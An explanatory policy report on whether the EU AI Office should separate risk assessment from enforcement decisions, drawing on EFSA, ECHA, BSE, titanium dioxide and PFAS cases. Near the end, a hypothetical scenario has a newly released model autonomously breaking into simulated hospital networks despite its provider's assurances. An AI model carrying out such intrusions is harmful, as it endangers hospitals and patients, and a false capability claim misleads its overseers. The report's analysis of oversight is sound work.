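# Should the EU AI Office separate risk assessment from regulatory decisions? The record of food and chemicals regulation

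## What are risk assessment and risk management, and why did the EU separate them?

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, judges how dangerous the most capable AI models are and prepares the Commission's decisions against the companies that develop them. EU food and chemicals law gives those two tasks to different bodies. Should the EU do the same for AI?

The Office enforces the part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, that covers general-purpose AI models. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and include those behind chatbots and agents. Providers of the most capable ones have extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to models at that level. This report compares the Office with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

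### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of what harm something can do, how likely that harm is and how certain the estimate is. Risk management is deciding what to do about the risk, which requires weighing the assessment against costs, benefits, law and public values.

Fish makes a good example. Large predatory species such as swordfish build up methylmercury, a form of mercury that can harm the brain of an unborn child. A classical assessment of that risk has four steps:

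1. **Hazard identification.** Can the substance cause harm at all? Methylmercury can, to the developing nervous system.
2. **Hazard characterisation.** How does the harm depend on the dose? Toxicologists use studies of people and animals to estimate how much a person can take in every week without appreciable harm.
3. **Exposure assessment.** How much do people actually take in? A woman who weighs 60 kilograms and eats 200 grams a week of fish with 1 milligram of mercury per kilogram takes in 0.2 milligrams, or about 3.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.
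4. **Risk characterisation.** The assessors compare the results of steps 2 and 3. They report which groups exceed the tolerable intake, by how much, and how sure they are.

None of this determines what a government should do. It could cap the mercury in fish on sale, advise pregnant women to eat other species, or take no action. The choice depends on what fish contributes to a healthy diet, what a cap would cost fishing communities, whether people follow dietary advice, and how much risk the public will accept. Toxicologists have no special authority on most of these questions.

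Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the basic act of EU food law, has the same definitions. A hazard is an agent in food, or a condition of food, that could harm health. Risk is a function of the probability and severity of that harm. Mercury, for example, is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on who eats how much. Risk assessment is a "scientifically based process" with the four steps above, and risk management is "the process, distinct from risk assessment, of weighing policy alternatives". Risk analysis, as the law defines it, consists of these two and risk communication, which is the exchange of information among assessors, managers, businesses and the public.

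### The Red Book and the Codex

The idea comes from the United States, where disputes over saccharin, nitrites, asbestos and other substances had cast doubt on the scientific basis of regulation around 1980. Congress ordered a study of how federal agencies assess risks, which produced the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known to specialists as the Red Book. It had the same four steps but called the second one "dose-response assessment", as the National Academies Press' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* notes.

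*Recommendations*, the closing chapter of the Red Book (National Academies Press), advises agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and choosing among ways to control them. If economic or political considerations even appear to shape the science, the assessment loses credibility and the decision can lose legitimacy.

The same committee advised against separate organisations. The American Industrial Health Council, a manufacturers' group, had proposed taking assessment out of the regulatory agencies, as had a bill in the House of Representatives. The committee surveyed how the agencies organised the work and found "no clear evidence" that the influence of policy on science depended on the degree of administrative separation. It also saw drawbacks to separation. Assessors need to know which control options are being considered, because each option implies a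 different exposure to calculate. Managers need to hear directly from assessors how weak the evidence is and which assumptions most affect the result. Above all, the committee thought the basic problem with risk assessment was sparse and uncertain data, which no reorganisation would improve. It suspected that many advocates of new structures disliked the regulations that the old ones had produced.

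The committee recommended a set of procedures instead. An agency would publish its full written assessment before making a decision. A panel of independent scientists would review the assessment, but could not bind the agency. Uniform guidelines would govern the assumptions that assessors make where data are missing. This is still the best-argued case against splitting an agency in two, though its evidence is a survey of US federal agencies in the early 1980s, and the committee's chairman described its judgments as "necessarily subjective".

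The distinction moved from Washington to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, through which two UN organisations, the FAO and the WHO, set international food standards. Since 1997 the commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* have called for "functional separation" of the two tasks, while adding that some interaction is essential. Functional separation means keeping the tasks apart within one body by using different units, staff and procedures. Institutional separation goes further and gives them to legally distinct bodies, which the Codex has never demanded. The commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) give three reasons for functional separation: it protects the integrity of the science, avoids confusion about who does what, and reduces conflicts of interest. When the commission rewrote the text for national governments, in the *Working Principles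 for Risk Analysis for Food Safety for Application by Governments* (2007), it softened the demand with the words "to the degree practicable".

An assessment also depends on value-laden choices that the fish example does not show, such as whether to protect the average consumer or the people who eat the most, which harms to count, and what to assume where studies are missing. The Codex calls these choices risk assessment policy. Under its 2003 principles, managers make them before the assessment starts, in consultation with the assessors. Managers also decide what the remaining uncertainty means for the decision. So even on paper, the division between assessment and management does not neatly separate science from values, and later critics have asked whether anyone can maintain it at all.

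### Mad cow disease and the reform of 1997

Until the mid-1990s, few people in EU food policy talked about risk assessment and risk management. That changed with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle. In March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a new, deadly brain disease in humans.

The European Parliament opened an inquiry. According to The Independent's *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis*, its final report found both the Commission and the British government guilty of "misdemeanours and failures", did not allege a deliberate cover-up, and demanded an overhaul of the Commission's expert committees. Those committees sat inside the departments responsible for industry and agriculture. James, Kemper and Pascal (1999), three scientists who later advised the Commission, wrote in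 *A European Food and Public Health Authority* that consumers and parliamentarians took this as a sign that industry came before safety. The weekly European Voice reported in *Checking out the new EU team tasked with improving standards* (1997), archived by European Sources Online, that parts of the Commission had appeared keener to prop up the beef market than to inform the public. In another article in the same archive, an unnamed official on the inquiry alleged that the Commission changed the membership of its Scientific Veterinary Committee after one controversial note.

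The BSE crisis discredited a system in which the department that looked after the beef market also hosted the safety advice, but it is much less clear that a separate body would have seen the danger sooner. Demortain's *Institutional Polymorphism* (2008), a study of how EFSA got its design, describes an "accepted narrative" in Brussels that British veterinarians had captured the agriculture department, which then ignored the danger, and that too little separation was to blame. (Capture means that a public body serves those it regulates, or its political masters, instead of its mandate.) Permanand and Vos, in *EU regulatory agencies and health protection*, report that the inquests also found that the Commission lacked the expertise and organisation to handle highly technical questions. According to the European Commission's *The Scientific Steering Committee (SSC)*, a short history of its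 post-BSE advisers, nobody had a diagnostic test or a cure, or knew for certain what caused the disease.

Parliament gave the Commission until the end of 1997 to reform or face censure, as The Irish Times reported in *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*. The Commission dissolved its main scientific committees and put new ones under Directorate-General XXIV, which had until then dealt mostly with consumers' economic interests. *Consumer health and food safety*, published by CORDIS, describes the change as separating responsibility for legislation, which stayed outside that department, from responsibility for scientific advice and control. Eight specialised committees replaced six, with a Scientific Steering Committee above them. More than 1,500 experts applied for seats, members had to declare their interests, and the committees published their opinions almost at once.

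This was functional separation. Commission officials still staffed the scientists' secretariat, but they worked in a department with no farming or industrial interests to promote.

### From a department to an agency

The arrangement lasted about six years, and the Commission thought well of it. The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) proposed an agency to take over the work. It criticized the 1997 committees' lack of capacity but did not accuse them of bias. The committees had delivered some 256 opinions and could not keep up with demand, and when dioxin was found in the food chain in 1999, they could respond only by postponing other work.

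The White Paper argued that a separate legal body was needed to secure confidence. The new authority would have to act independently of outside pressure and also "be accepted as doing so by all parties concerned". There were also political reasons. The whole Commission had resigned in 1999 amid accusations over BSE and corruption, and its incoming president, Romano Prodi, promised a food agency within months. Demortain reads this partly as a way to shift the blame for future food scares. The 1997 separation had also weakened by then, because in October 1999 the Commission moved its units for animal health, plant health and feed into the department that housed the scientists.

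James and colleagues had compared four options for the Commission: a directorate inside a department, an independent Commission service, an office shared between the EU institutions, and an agency. They favoured a new authority with many features of the shared office. They considered a seat in Brussels essential so that scientists and decision-makers could talk quickly in a crisis, but EFSA ended up in Parma. They complained that the existing committees heard almost nothing from risk managers about practical options, and they warned against advice "divorced from the realities of what consumers have to confront". The Red Book had raised the same worry, although James and colleagues wanted a new institution.

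The Commission never proposed to give the agency power to decide, and its White Paper gave three reasons. A transfer of regulatory powers could dilute democratic accountability. The Commission needed both regulatory power and control of national authorities to do its job under the treaties. The existing treaties also did not allow an agency with regulatory power. The Commission left open a later extension of the agency's role, once there was experience to judge by.

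The European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation 178/2002 in January 2002. Article 22 establishes the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to provide scientific advice and independent information and to communicate about risks. Under Article 6, risk assessments must be independent, objective and transparent. Risk managers must "take into account" EFSA's opinions but do not have to follow them. They must also consider other legitimate factors and, where it applies, the precautionary principle. A recital lists some of these factors, including societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental concerns and the feasibility of controls. The legislators also wanted assessors and managers to work together, so Article 22(8) requires EFSA, the Commission and the member states to cooperate to keep risk assessment, management and communication coherent. The Scientific Steering Committee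 held its last meeting in April 2003, and EFSA took over its work.

The EU did not apply this separation to every product. Demortain points out that its medicines agency, which began work in 1995, itself prepares the decisions on marketing approval, and that its experts weigh risks, benefits and many other factors in one evaluation. EFSA's designers rejected that model because they saw food as more political and believed scientists had no standing to arbitrate between the cultures, values and economic interests involved.

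### Acting before the science is settled

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's regulation sets a narrower rule. Authorities must first assess the available information. If "the possibility of harmful effects on health is identified but scientific uncertainty persists", they may adopt provisional measures while they wait for the data for a fuller assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the EU's chosen level of health protection requires, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

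Article 7 therefore leaves precaution to risk managers. EFSA states what it does not know, and the Commission and member states decide whether that uncertainty justifies acting. The Codex Alimentarius Commission is less strict about leaving precaution to managers. It calls precaution "an inherent element of risk analysis" and expects the assumptions in an assessment to reflect uncertainty too. An assessor who fills a gap in the mercury data with a cautious assumption is applying precaution before risk managers are involved.

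## How does the separation work in food and chemicals law?

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, toys, medicines and, until 2022, food. EU food law covered it as the additive E 171, while the question under EU chemicals law was whether inhaling its dust causes cancer. In both cases a scientific body gave an opinion and the Commission followed it. The resulting food ban is still in force, but the EU's courts annulled the cancer classification.

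### From a mandate to a ban

An EFSA procedure usually begins with a mandate, a written question from the Commission with a deadline. Article 29 of the EU's food regulation lets the Commission ask about anything within EFSA's mission. The European Parliament and the member states can also ask questions, and EFSA can take up a subject on its own initiative. A panel of outside scientists, rather than EFSA's management, writes the opinion and is responsible for it. Commission officials then draft a legal measure, and a committee of national officials votes on it.

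EFSA issued three opinions on E 171 before the Commission acted, according to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/63* (2022). EU law required EFSA to reassess every additive permitted before 2009, and in September 2016 its panel reported that the margins of safety for E 171 gave no cause for concern. But the panel lacked the studies to set an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The Commission called for data in January 2017. Manufacturers proposed a new specification for the additive, and EFSA answered in July 2019 that the specification should cover particle size and that the toxicology should be reassessed using its 2018 guidance on nanomaterials. The Commission gave EFSA the mandate for that reassessment in March 2020.

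France's own agency, ANSES, reviewed the additive. EFSA replied in 2019 that the review repeated known data gaps and contained nothing to invalidate EFSA's conclusions, according to EFSA's *Titanium dioxide*. France banned E 171 anyway from January 2020, without waiting for the EU. The European Parliament asked for an EU-wide ban because the additive only makes food look better, according to IFST's *EFSA updated scientific opinion on Titanium dioxide (E171)*. This is a risk manager's argument, since it concerns how much uncertainty people should accept for better-looking food rather than how toxic the additive is. The Commission could have weighed it at once but chose to wait for EFSA.

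EFSA published its third opinion, *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive*, in May 2021. The panel could not rule out genotoxicity, meaning damage to DNA. The gut absorbs little of the pigment, but the particles can accumulate in the body, and up to half of them are nanoparticles, smaller than 100 nanometres. According to the abstract, the panel could not tell whether the DNA damage stops below some dose or above some particle size, and nobody had done a suitable study of whether the nanoparticles cause cancer. The panel therefore could not set a safe daily intake, and it concluded that E 171 could no longer be considered safe in food.

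This change came partly from the panel's method. The panel followed the 2018 guidance, written by EFSA's own Scientific Committee, and considered studies of titanium dioxide nanoparticles from before 2016, which its predecessors had not identified as relevant. Choosing which studies count is arguably a matter of risk assessment policy, which risk managers should settle in advance under the Codex principles.

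EFSA stressed that the European Commission and the member states, not EFSA, would decide whether to ban the additive. But EU law permits only additives that raise no safety concern, so the panel's conclusion largely settled that question. The Commission gave that conclusion as its only reason for the ban.

The Commission made its own decisions about timing and exceptions. Because EFSA had found no immediate health concern, the Commission let manufacturers go on placing food with E 171 on the market until 7 August 2022, and shops could sell that food until its "use by" or minimum durability date. Many essential pills also contain the pigment. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advised in September 2021 that manufacturers would have to reformulate each product individually, which could take several years, and that requiring this would almost certainly cause significant shortages. The Commission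 let medicines keep the pigment and committed to reviewing the exception within three years. The rules for food and medicines differ because the Commission weighed the pigment's risk in medicines against the benefit of having them. EFSA had assessed only its use in food.

### The vote

Comitology is the procedure in which committees of member states vote on the Commission's draft implementing decisions. For food, this is the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed. A draft passes with a qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In the ordinary procedure, the same majority against a draft stops it. If a health measure gets neither majority, the Commission can take it to an appeal committee, and if that committee also deadlocks, the Commission may adopt the measure alone.

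Food additives come under an older version, in which Parliament and the Council can also veto a draft the committee has approved. The Council received the E 171 draft on 29 October 2021, according to the cover note on the Council of the European Union's *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX amending Annexes II and III* (2021). Neither institution blocked it, and the Commission adopted the ban on 14 January 2022.

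Outsiders can follow the scientific half of this procedure more easily than the political half. EFSA publishes its opinions and the reasoning behind them, but in 2021 the Commission refused to give the law firm Covington & Burling documents showing the positions of 22 member states in the Standing Committee. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2026 that the Commission should have released them, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission should have made public positions taken by Member States*.

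### The chemicals agency and its two committees

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*), companies do the first part of the risk assessment. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with ECHA and supply data on its properties. From ten tonnes a year, it must also supply its own safety assessment. ECHA checks a share of these files and can demand missing studies. Member states evaluate individual substances that worry them, which can lead to more testing or to a proposal for EU action.

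One such action is a restriction, which bans or limits the manufacture, sale or use of a substance. A member state usually writes the proposal, or ECHA does so at the Commission's request. Two committees of experts nominated by the member states then examine it. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) judges the risks to health and the environment. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) judges what the restriction would cost society and whether alternatives exist. By law, RAC has nine months and SEAC twelve. The Commission then drafts the restriction, and member states vote on it in another comitology body, the REACH Committee.

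The largest current case is the proposal to restrict PFAS, a family of thousands of very persistent "forever chemicals". Five national authorities submitted it in early 2023. RAC's final opinion came about three years later, on 2 March 2026 (Linklaters, *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*). The same month, SEAC published a draft opinion on whether the restriction is proportionate, given the alternatives, the costs, the transition periods and the effects on each sector. Both committees supported an EU-wide restriction with exceptions for some uses. SEAC also argued that only EU-wide action would avoid distorting trade (Warmington 2026, *ECHA committees support PFAS restriction*). SEAC planned to finish by the end of 2026, after a 60-day consultation, and the Commission would then make its proposal.

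EFSA has no equivalent of SEAC, ECHA's committee for socio-economic analysis. EU food law classes the weighing of policy alternatives as risk management. At ECHA, experts do much of this weighing before the Commission drafts a measure. They do it in a separate committee from the one that assesses risk, so ECHA has a form of functional separation inside an agency that is institutionally separate from the Commission. The Commission and the member states still make the final choice, but they start from a published expert view on whether the measure's benefits justify its costs.

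Environmental groups think this arrangement biases the result. The campaign federation EEB (2023) argues that both committees concentrate on what they can quantify. Its example is the restriction of bisphenol A, a chemical used in till receipts. The committees left out the exposure of people who touch a receipt and then put their hand to their mouth, although the calculated risk was already very close to ECHA's threshold. Such an omission can decide a case even though it looks like a technical detail. But SEAC publishes its draft for comment, so critics can find the omission much more easily than if officials weighed the same considerations in a closed meeting.

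Critics also complain about delay, and much of that criticism concerns the Commission. Some of the most hazardous chemicals need an authorisation for each use. RAC and SEAC have ten months to produce their draft opinions on an application, and the Commission later makes the decision. However good the opinions are, a company that applied in time may keep using the substance until the Commission decides. The environmental law group ClientEarth found that companies had applied in time in more than 90% of cases.

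### Titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen

Classification, the other main route through ECHA, attaches a legal label to a substance, such as "suspected of causing cancer". It covers only the hazard and doesn't estimate exposure, so SEAC has no part in it. It also involves no comitology vote, because the Commission adopts the classification as a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can veto.

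In 2016 ANSES proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. RAC preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen in its 2017 opinion. The Commission wrote RAC's classification into law in 2019 for powders in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued.

The case depended on one experiment, in which rats breathed in the dust. Lungs can clear a limited amount of dust. Beyond that, it builds up and causes inflammation, and tumours that follow may be due to the overload and provide little evidence of the substance's own effects. RAC had to establish that the overload in this experiment was acceptable, so it had to calculate how much space the dust had taken up in the lungs. Volume is mass divided by density, and RAC used the density of single particles. But particles this small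 clump together, and the clumps are less dense than the particles in them. If a clump is half as dense, the same mass of dust fills twice the volume.

The General Court held in November 2022 that RAC's finding that the overload was acceptable was implausible, because RAC had not taken the clumping into account. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the Commission made the same manifest error by following RAC. As a second ground, the judges held that a substance can be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the intrinsic property to cause cancer, and here the danger depended on the size, form and quantity of the particles. RAC itself had called the toxicity "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

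France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended overturning the annulment, as Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide* reports. The court upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025, on narrower reasoning. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) explains that the General Court had overstepped its role by deciding for itself whether RAC's density value was appropriate, a scientific question. The annulment stood because RAC had failed to consider all the relevant factors. The court did not examine the argument about intrinsic properties.

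So judges may tell an expert committee that it overlooked something, but not what it should have concluded. The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux thinks this distinction reflects a reluctance to review scientific errors openly. The distinction is certainly a fine one, because judges need some scientific knowledge to see that clumping matters. Either way, the Commission's measure was struck down because of RAC's mistake.

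The evidence was enough for a ban in food but not for a warning label on powder because the two opinions concerned different routes into the body and the burdens of proof differ. An additive may stay on the market only if the evidence shows it to be safe, so a doubt that EFSA could not dispel led to its removal. Classification as a carcinogen requires reliable and acceptable studies showing that the substance meets the criteria. Legislators set these burdens of proof, and their choice shaped both outcomes at least as much as the scientists did.

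### When the decision-maker disagrees with the scientists

EFSA's opinions do not bind the Commission, but the Commission cannot simply ignore them. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, decided in September 2002. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) gives a detailed account.

Farmers used the antibiotic virginiamycin to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned it in feed, fearing that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, one of the advisory committees that preceded EFSA. In July 1998 the committee replied that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that a full assessment would have to wait for figures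 on how much resistance was transferred. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee responded only that it contained nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, on a Commission proposal, withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the decision in court and lost on every point.

The court held that the committee's role was advisory. EU institutions may depart from an opinion, but they must explain why, and the science behind their explanation must be "at least commensurate" with the science in the opinion. They need not prove that the risk is real, but they may not act on a purely hypothetical one. They may act without consulting the EU's scientific committee on the relevant evidence only in exceptional circumstances, which the court accepted existed in this case. A committee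 of national officials is no substitute, because it is not independent. The court also noted that the Council had relied on parts of the scientific committee's analysis but drawn a different conclusion.

Segnana approves of the result, because it keeps political decisions open to review while leaving them with politicians. The court gave its reason in the judgment: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." The committee members had no democratic mandate to decide how much risk Europeans should run, but they were arguably already giving a view on that when they wrote that the data did not justify a ban.

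The test is hard for the Commission to meet because its scientific advisers now work in an agency. To contradict EFSA on the science, officials need a scientific argument comparable to EFSA's, which requires expertise of their own or from elsewhere. They can more easily accept the science and base their decision on something else, such as feasibility or the supply of medicines, as the Commission did with E 171 in pills.

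### Medicines, and how strict the separation is

The EMA's experts weigh a medicine's risks and benefits together and recommend, in a formal opinion, whether to authorise it. The Commission then takes the formal decision and nearly always follows the opinion. If it departs from the opinion, it must annex a detailed explanation.

Experts can make more of the decision about a medicine because its main risks and benefits both concern the same patient's health. With a food colour, consumers bear the risk, while much of the benefit goes to the companies that sell the food. Medicines also raise the political question of price, but the EMA leaves that to national health systems.

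| Procedure | What the experts judge | Who weighs benefits and costs | How the EU decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food additive (EFSA) | Safety | Commission and member states | Commission, after a comitology vote |
| Restriction (ECHA) | Risk, alternatives and costs | SEAC first, then Commission and member states | Commission, after a comitology vote |
| Classification (ECHA) | Hazard | Nobody, since only the hazard counts | Commission, by delegated act |
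| Medicine (EMA) | Quality, safety and efficacy | EMA for health benefits, national systems for price | Commission, nearly always following the opinion |

All four procedures strictly separate the legal power to decide from risk assessment, because the Commission adopts the measure and the agency cannot. EFSA's rules let Commission officials attend meetings of its scientific panels and clarify points when invited to, but forbid them from trying to influence the debate.

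The separation is much looser before and after those discussions. The Commission writes the mandate, so it decides which question the scientists answer and often when they answer it. Afterwards, a legal test such as "no safety concern" can turn a scientific conclusion into something close to a decision. De Boer, Morvillo and Röttger-Wirtz (*Fragmented Transparency*, 2023) observe that agencies are the first to apply the safety requirements in EU law to a specific product, and that the Commission relies heavily on the result. Permanand and Vos say the Commission often depends on its agencies, even though few agencies have decision-making powers.

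### One substance, one assessment

At least five public bodies (EFSA, ECHA, the EMA, ANSES and a Dutch authority) gave opinions on titanium dioxide between 2016 and 2021. The EU has since tried to reduce such duplication and conflict with a package of laws under the slogan "one substance, one assessment". Parliament approved the part that redistributes tasks by 469 votes to 126, with 50 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Re-attribution of scientific and technical tasks and improving cooperation among Union agencies*. That part, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. According to its recitals, conflicting scientific opinions have caused uncertainty among companies and a loss of public trust.

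The regulation moves more assessment work to the agencies, especially ECHA. One of the Commission's scientific committees used to write the guidelines on phthalates (a group of plastic softeners) in medical devices. ECHA now takes over that task, and the guidelines cover benefits as well as risks.

EFSA must look out for conflicts between its opinions and those of other bodies and try to resolve them. If that fails, the two bodies must publish a joint report on where they disagree and why, including differences of method. A risk manager could use this report to see whether the bodies disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be. When the conflict is with another EU body and concerns how hazardous a chemical is, the Commission may ask ECHA to propose a classification, which then goes to RAC.

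The reform also gives the experts a larger role in weighing costs. The Commission can now ask ECHA for a report on limits for persistent pollutants in waste, covering health, environmental and socio-economic effects. The report must propose specific limits, and SEAC then has nine months to give an opinion on them. The regulation does not require an opinion from RAC.

A companion law creates a shared data platform, which ECHA must set up by January 2029. The platform will link data from ECHA, EFSA, the EMA and the EU's environment and workplace safety agencies, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Establishing a common data platform on chemicals in Europe* (2026). The legislators doubted that ECHA's committees could handle all the extra work. They let member states nominate additional experts to SEAC's working groups and provided for its rapporteurs, the members who draft its opinions, to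 be paid. The Commission must also monitor the committees' workload and, where appropriate, propose changes to the law.

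## Who assesses and who decides under the AI Act today?

Food law divides risk assessment and decision-making among EFSA, the Commission and the member states. For general-purpose AI models, the AI Act gives nearly all of this work to the Commission. The main exception is the first risk assessment, which the company developing the model does.

### From the provider to the Commission

A provider's heaviest duties apply when its model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate others with equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 55, the provider must assess and mitigate those risks, test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The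 voluntary Code of Practice, which the AI Office drew up with developers and outside experts, explains how to do this. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Companies also assess their own products under REACH, but the AI Act does not require the Commission to get an opinion like those of ECHA's committees before it acts against a model. In November 2026, three civil society groups complained to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those on computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

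The AI Office checks the providers' work, and it prefers to start by talking. It calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues". If they are not enough, the Commission has had four formal powers since 2 August 2026:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can do this when documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.
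- Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Articles 91 and 92 mostly serve risk assessment, while Articles 93 and 101 serve risk management. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.

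Under Article 93, the Commission may require mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, restricting or recalling a model, a much harsher step, need only be "necessary and appropriate". The text does not require the Commission to finish a risk assessment first, though a court would probably expect solid evidence.

National governments have less say over AI models than over food. The AI Board, which has one representative per member state, advises the Commission. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation and inform it of any measures. But neither Article 93 nor Article 101 provides for a vote by a committee of member-state representatives (comitology) on a particular order or fine, so the Commission could recall an AI model without the kind of vote it needed to ban titanium dioxide in food.

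### One office with several jobs

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, although the Act refers to the two as if they were separate bodies. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission (Marcelin, 2026). The Commission placed the Office inside its department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), and made it subject to that department's annual management plan (European Commission, 2024). The commissioner in charge is Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty.

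In June 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after revelations about Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen answered that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports DG CONNECT.

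The AI Office's organisation chart shows a slight division between assessment and management. When the Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024, it gave one unit regulation and compliance, including investigations and sanctions, and another unit AI safety, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A lead scientific adviser now supports model testing. So the Office has two of the three ingredients of functional separation, namely different units and different staff for the two tasks.

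It lacks the third element, which is separate procedures. The enforcement articles and the implementing regulations give tasks to "the AI Office" or "the Commission" and never to a particular unit. They do not require the safety unit to finish its findings before the compliance unit starts on a case, or stop officials building a case from asking the safety unit to change a finding. The Commission can also reorganise the units at any time. The Office started with five units and now has six, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

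The other four units work on robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Their work includes getting more European companies to use AI and making the EU more competitive. After the BSE crisis, critics objected to a similar combination of promotion and safety advice.

### The Scientific Panel

The AI Office can call on outside scientists. Article 68 of the Act creates a Scientific Panel, and the Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. Most work in academia, and the rest come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector, according to the European Commission. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

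The panel advises on how to test models and which ones to classify as having systemic risk. It can also issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or meet the conditions for systemic risk. Its detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and they keep the panel close to the Office it advises:

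| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | The Commission selects up to 60 after an open call, for renewable two-year terms |
| Nationality | One to three per country where suitable candidates apply; at least four-fifths from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |
| Chair and vice-chair | The panel recommends them and the Commission appoints them |
| Secretariat | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service |
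| Rules of procedure | The secretariat proposes them and must agree to them; the panel adopts them by simple majority |
| Individual tasks | The Commission chooses the members, in consultation with the chair |
| Pay | For rapporteurs and contributors, on tasks that the AI Office has requested |

The conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover members' current ties. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past employment does not disqualify anyone, but members must declare any interest that people might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations along with members' CVs. The secretariat identifies and manages conflicts, and the AI Office may dismiss an expert who breaks the rules. Members may not take instructions from anyone,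 including the Commission.

Unlike EFSA's scientists, the AI panel relies on the enforcing body for part of its secretariat. The Commission's scientific committees of 1997 had a similar arrangement, but their secretariat sat in a department that was not responsible for promoting an industry.

The panel has no power to obtain information from a company directly. It must ask the AI Office, through a member whom the Commission has appointed as rapporteur for a task. At least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) must authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.

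If the Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons, and it must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions. If it agrees, it prepares a request for the Commission to send to the provider. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see the provider's answer, for a limited time, and the Office can withhold the answer even from them if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

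Some control of this kind is hard to avoid, because the information could include details of how to misuse or steal a model, and a leak from a 60-member panel would do damage. But it also means that the enforcer decides what evidence its independent advisers may see. A member who suspects that the AI Office has been too lenient with a provider would need the Office's consent to get the documents that could prove it.

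### A qualified alert, from suspicion to fine

Suppose an outside research group publishes tests in which a newly released model breaks into simulated hospital networks without human help. The provider had told the AI Office that the model could not do this. What happens next under the AI Act?

1. **Suspicion: assessment, by panel members.** Several members of the panel read the study and decide to prepare an alert, which they may do on their own initiative. The rules provide no pay for this, because the AI Office did not request it. The members would like to see the provider's own test results, but only an appointed rapporteur can apply for those, so they may have to rely on public evidence.
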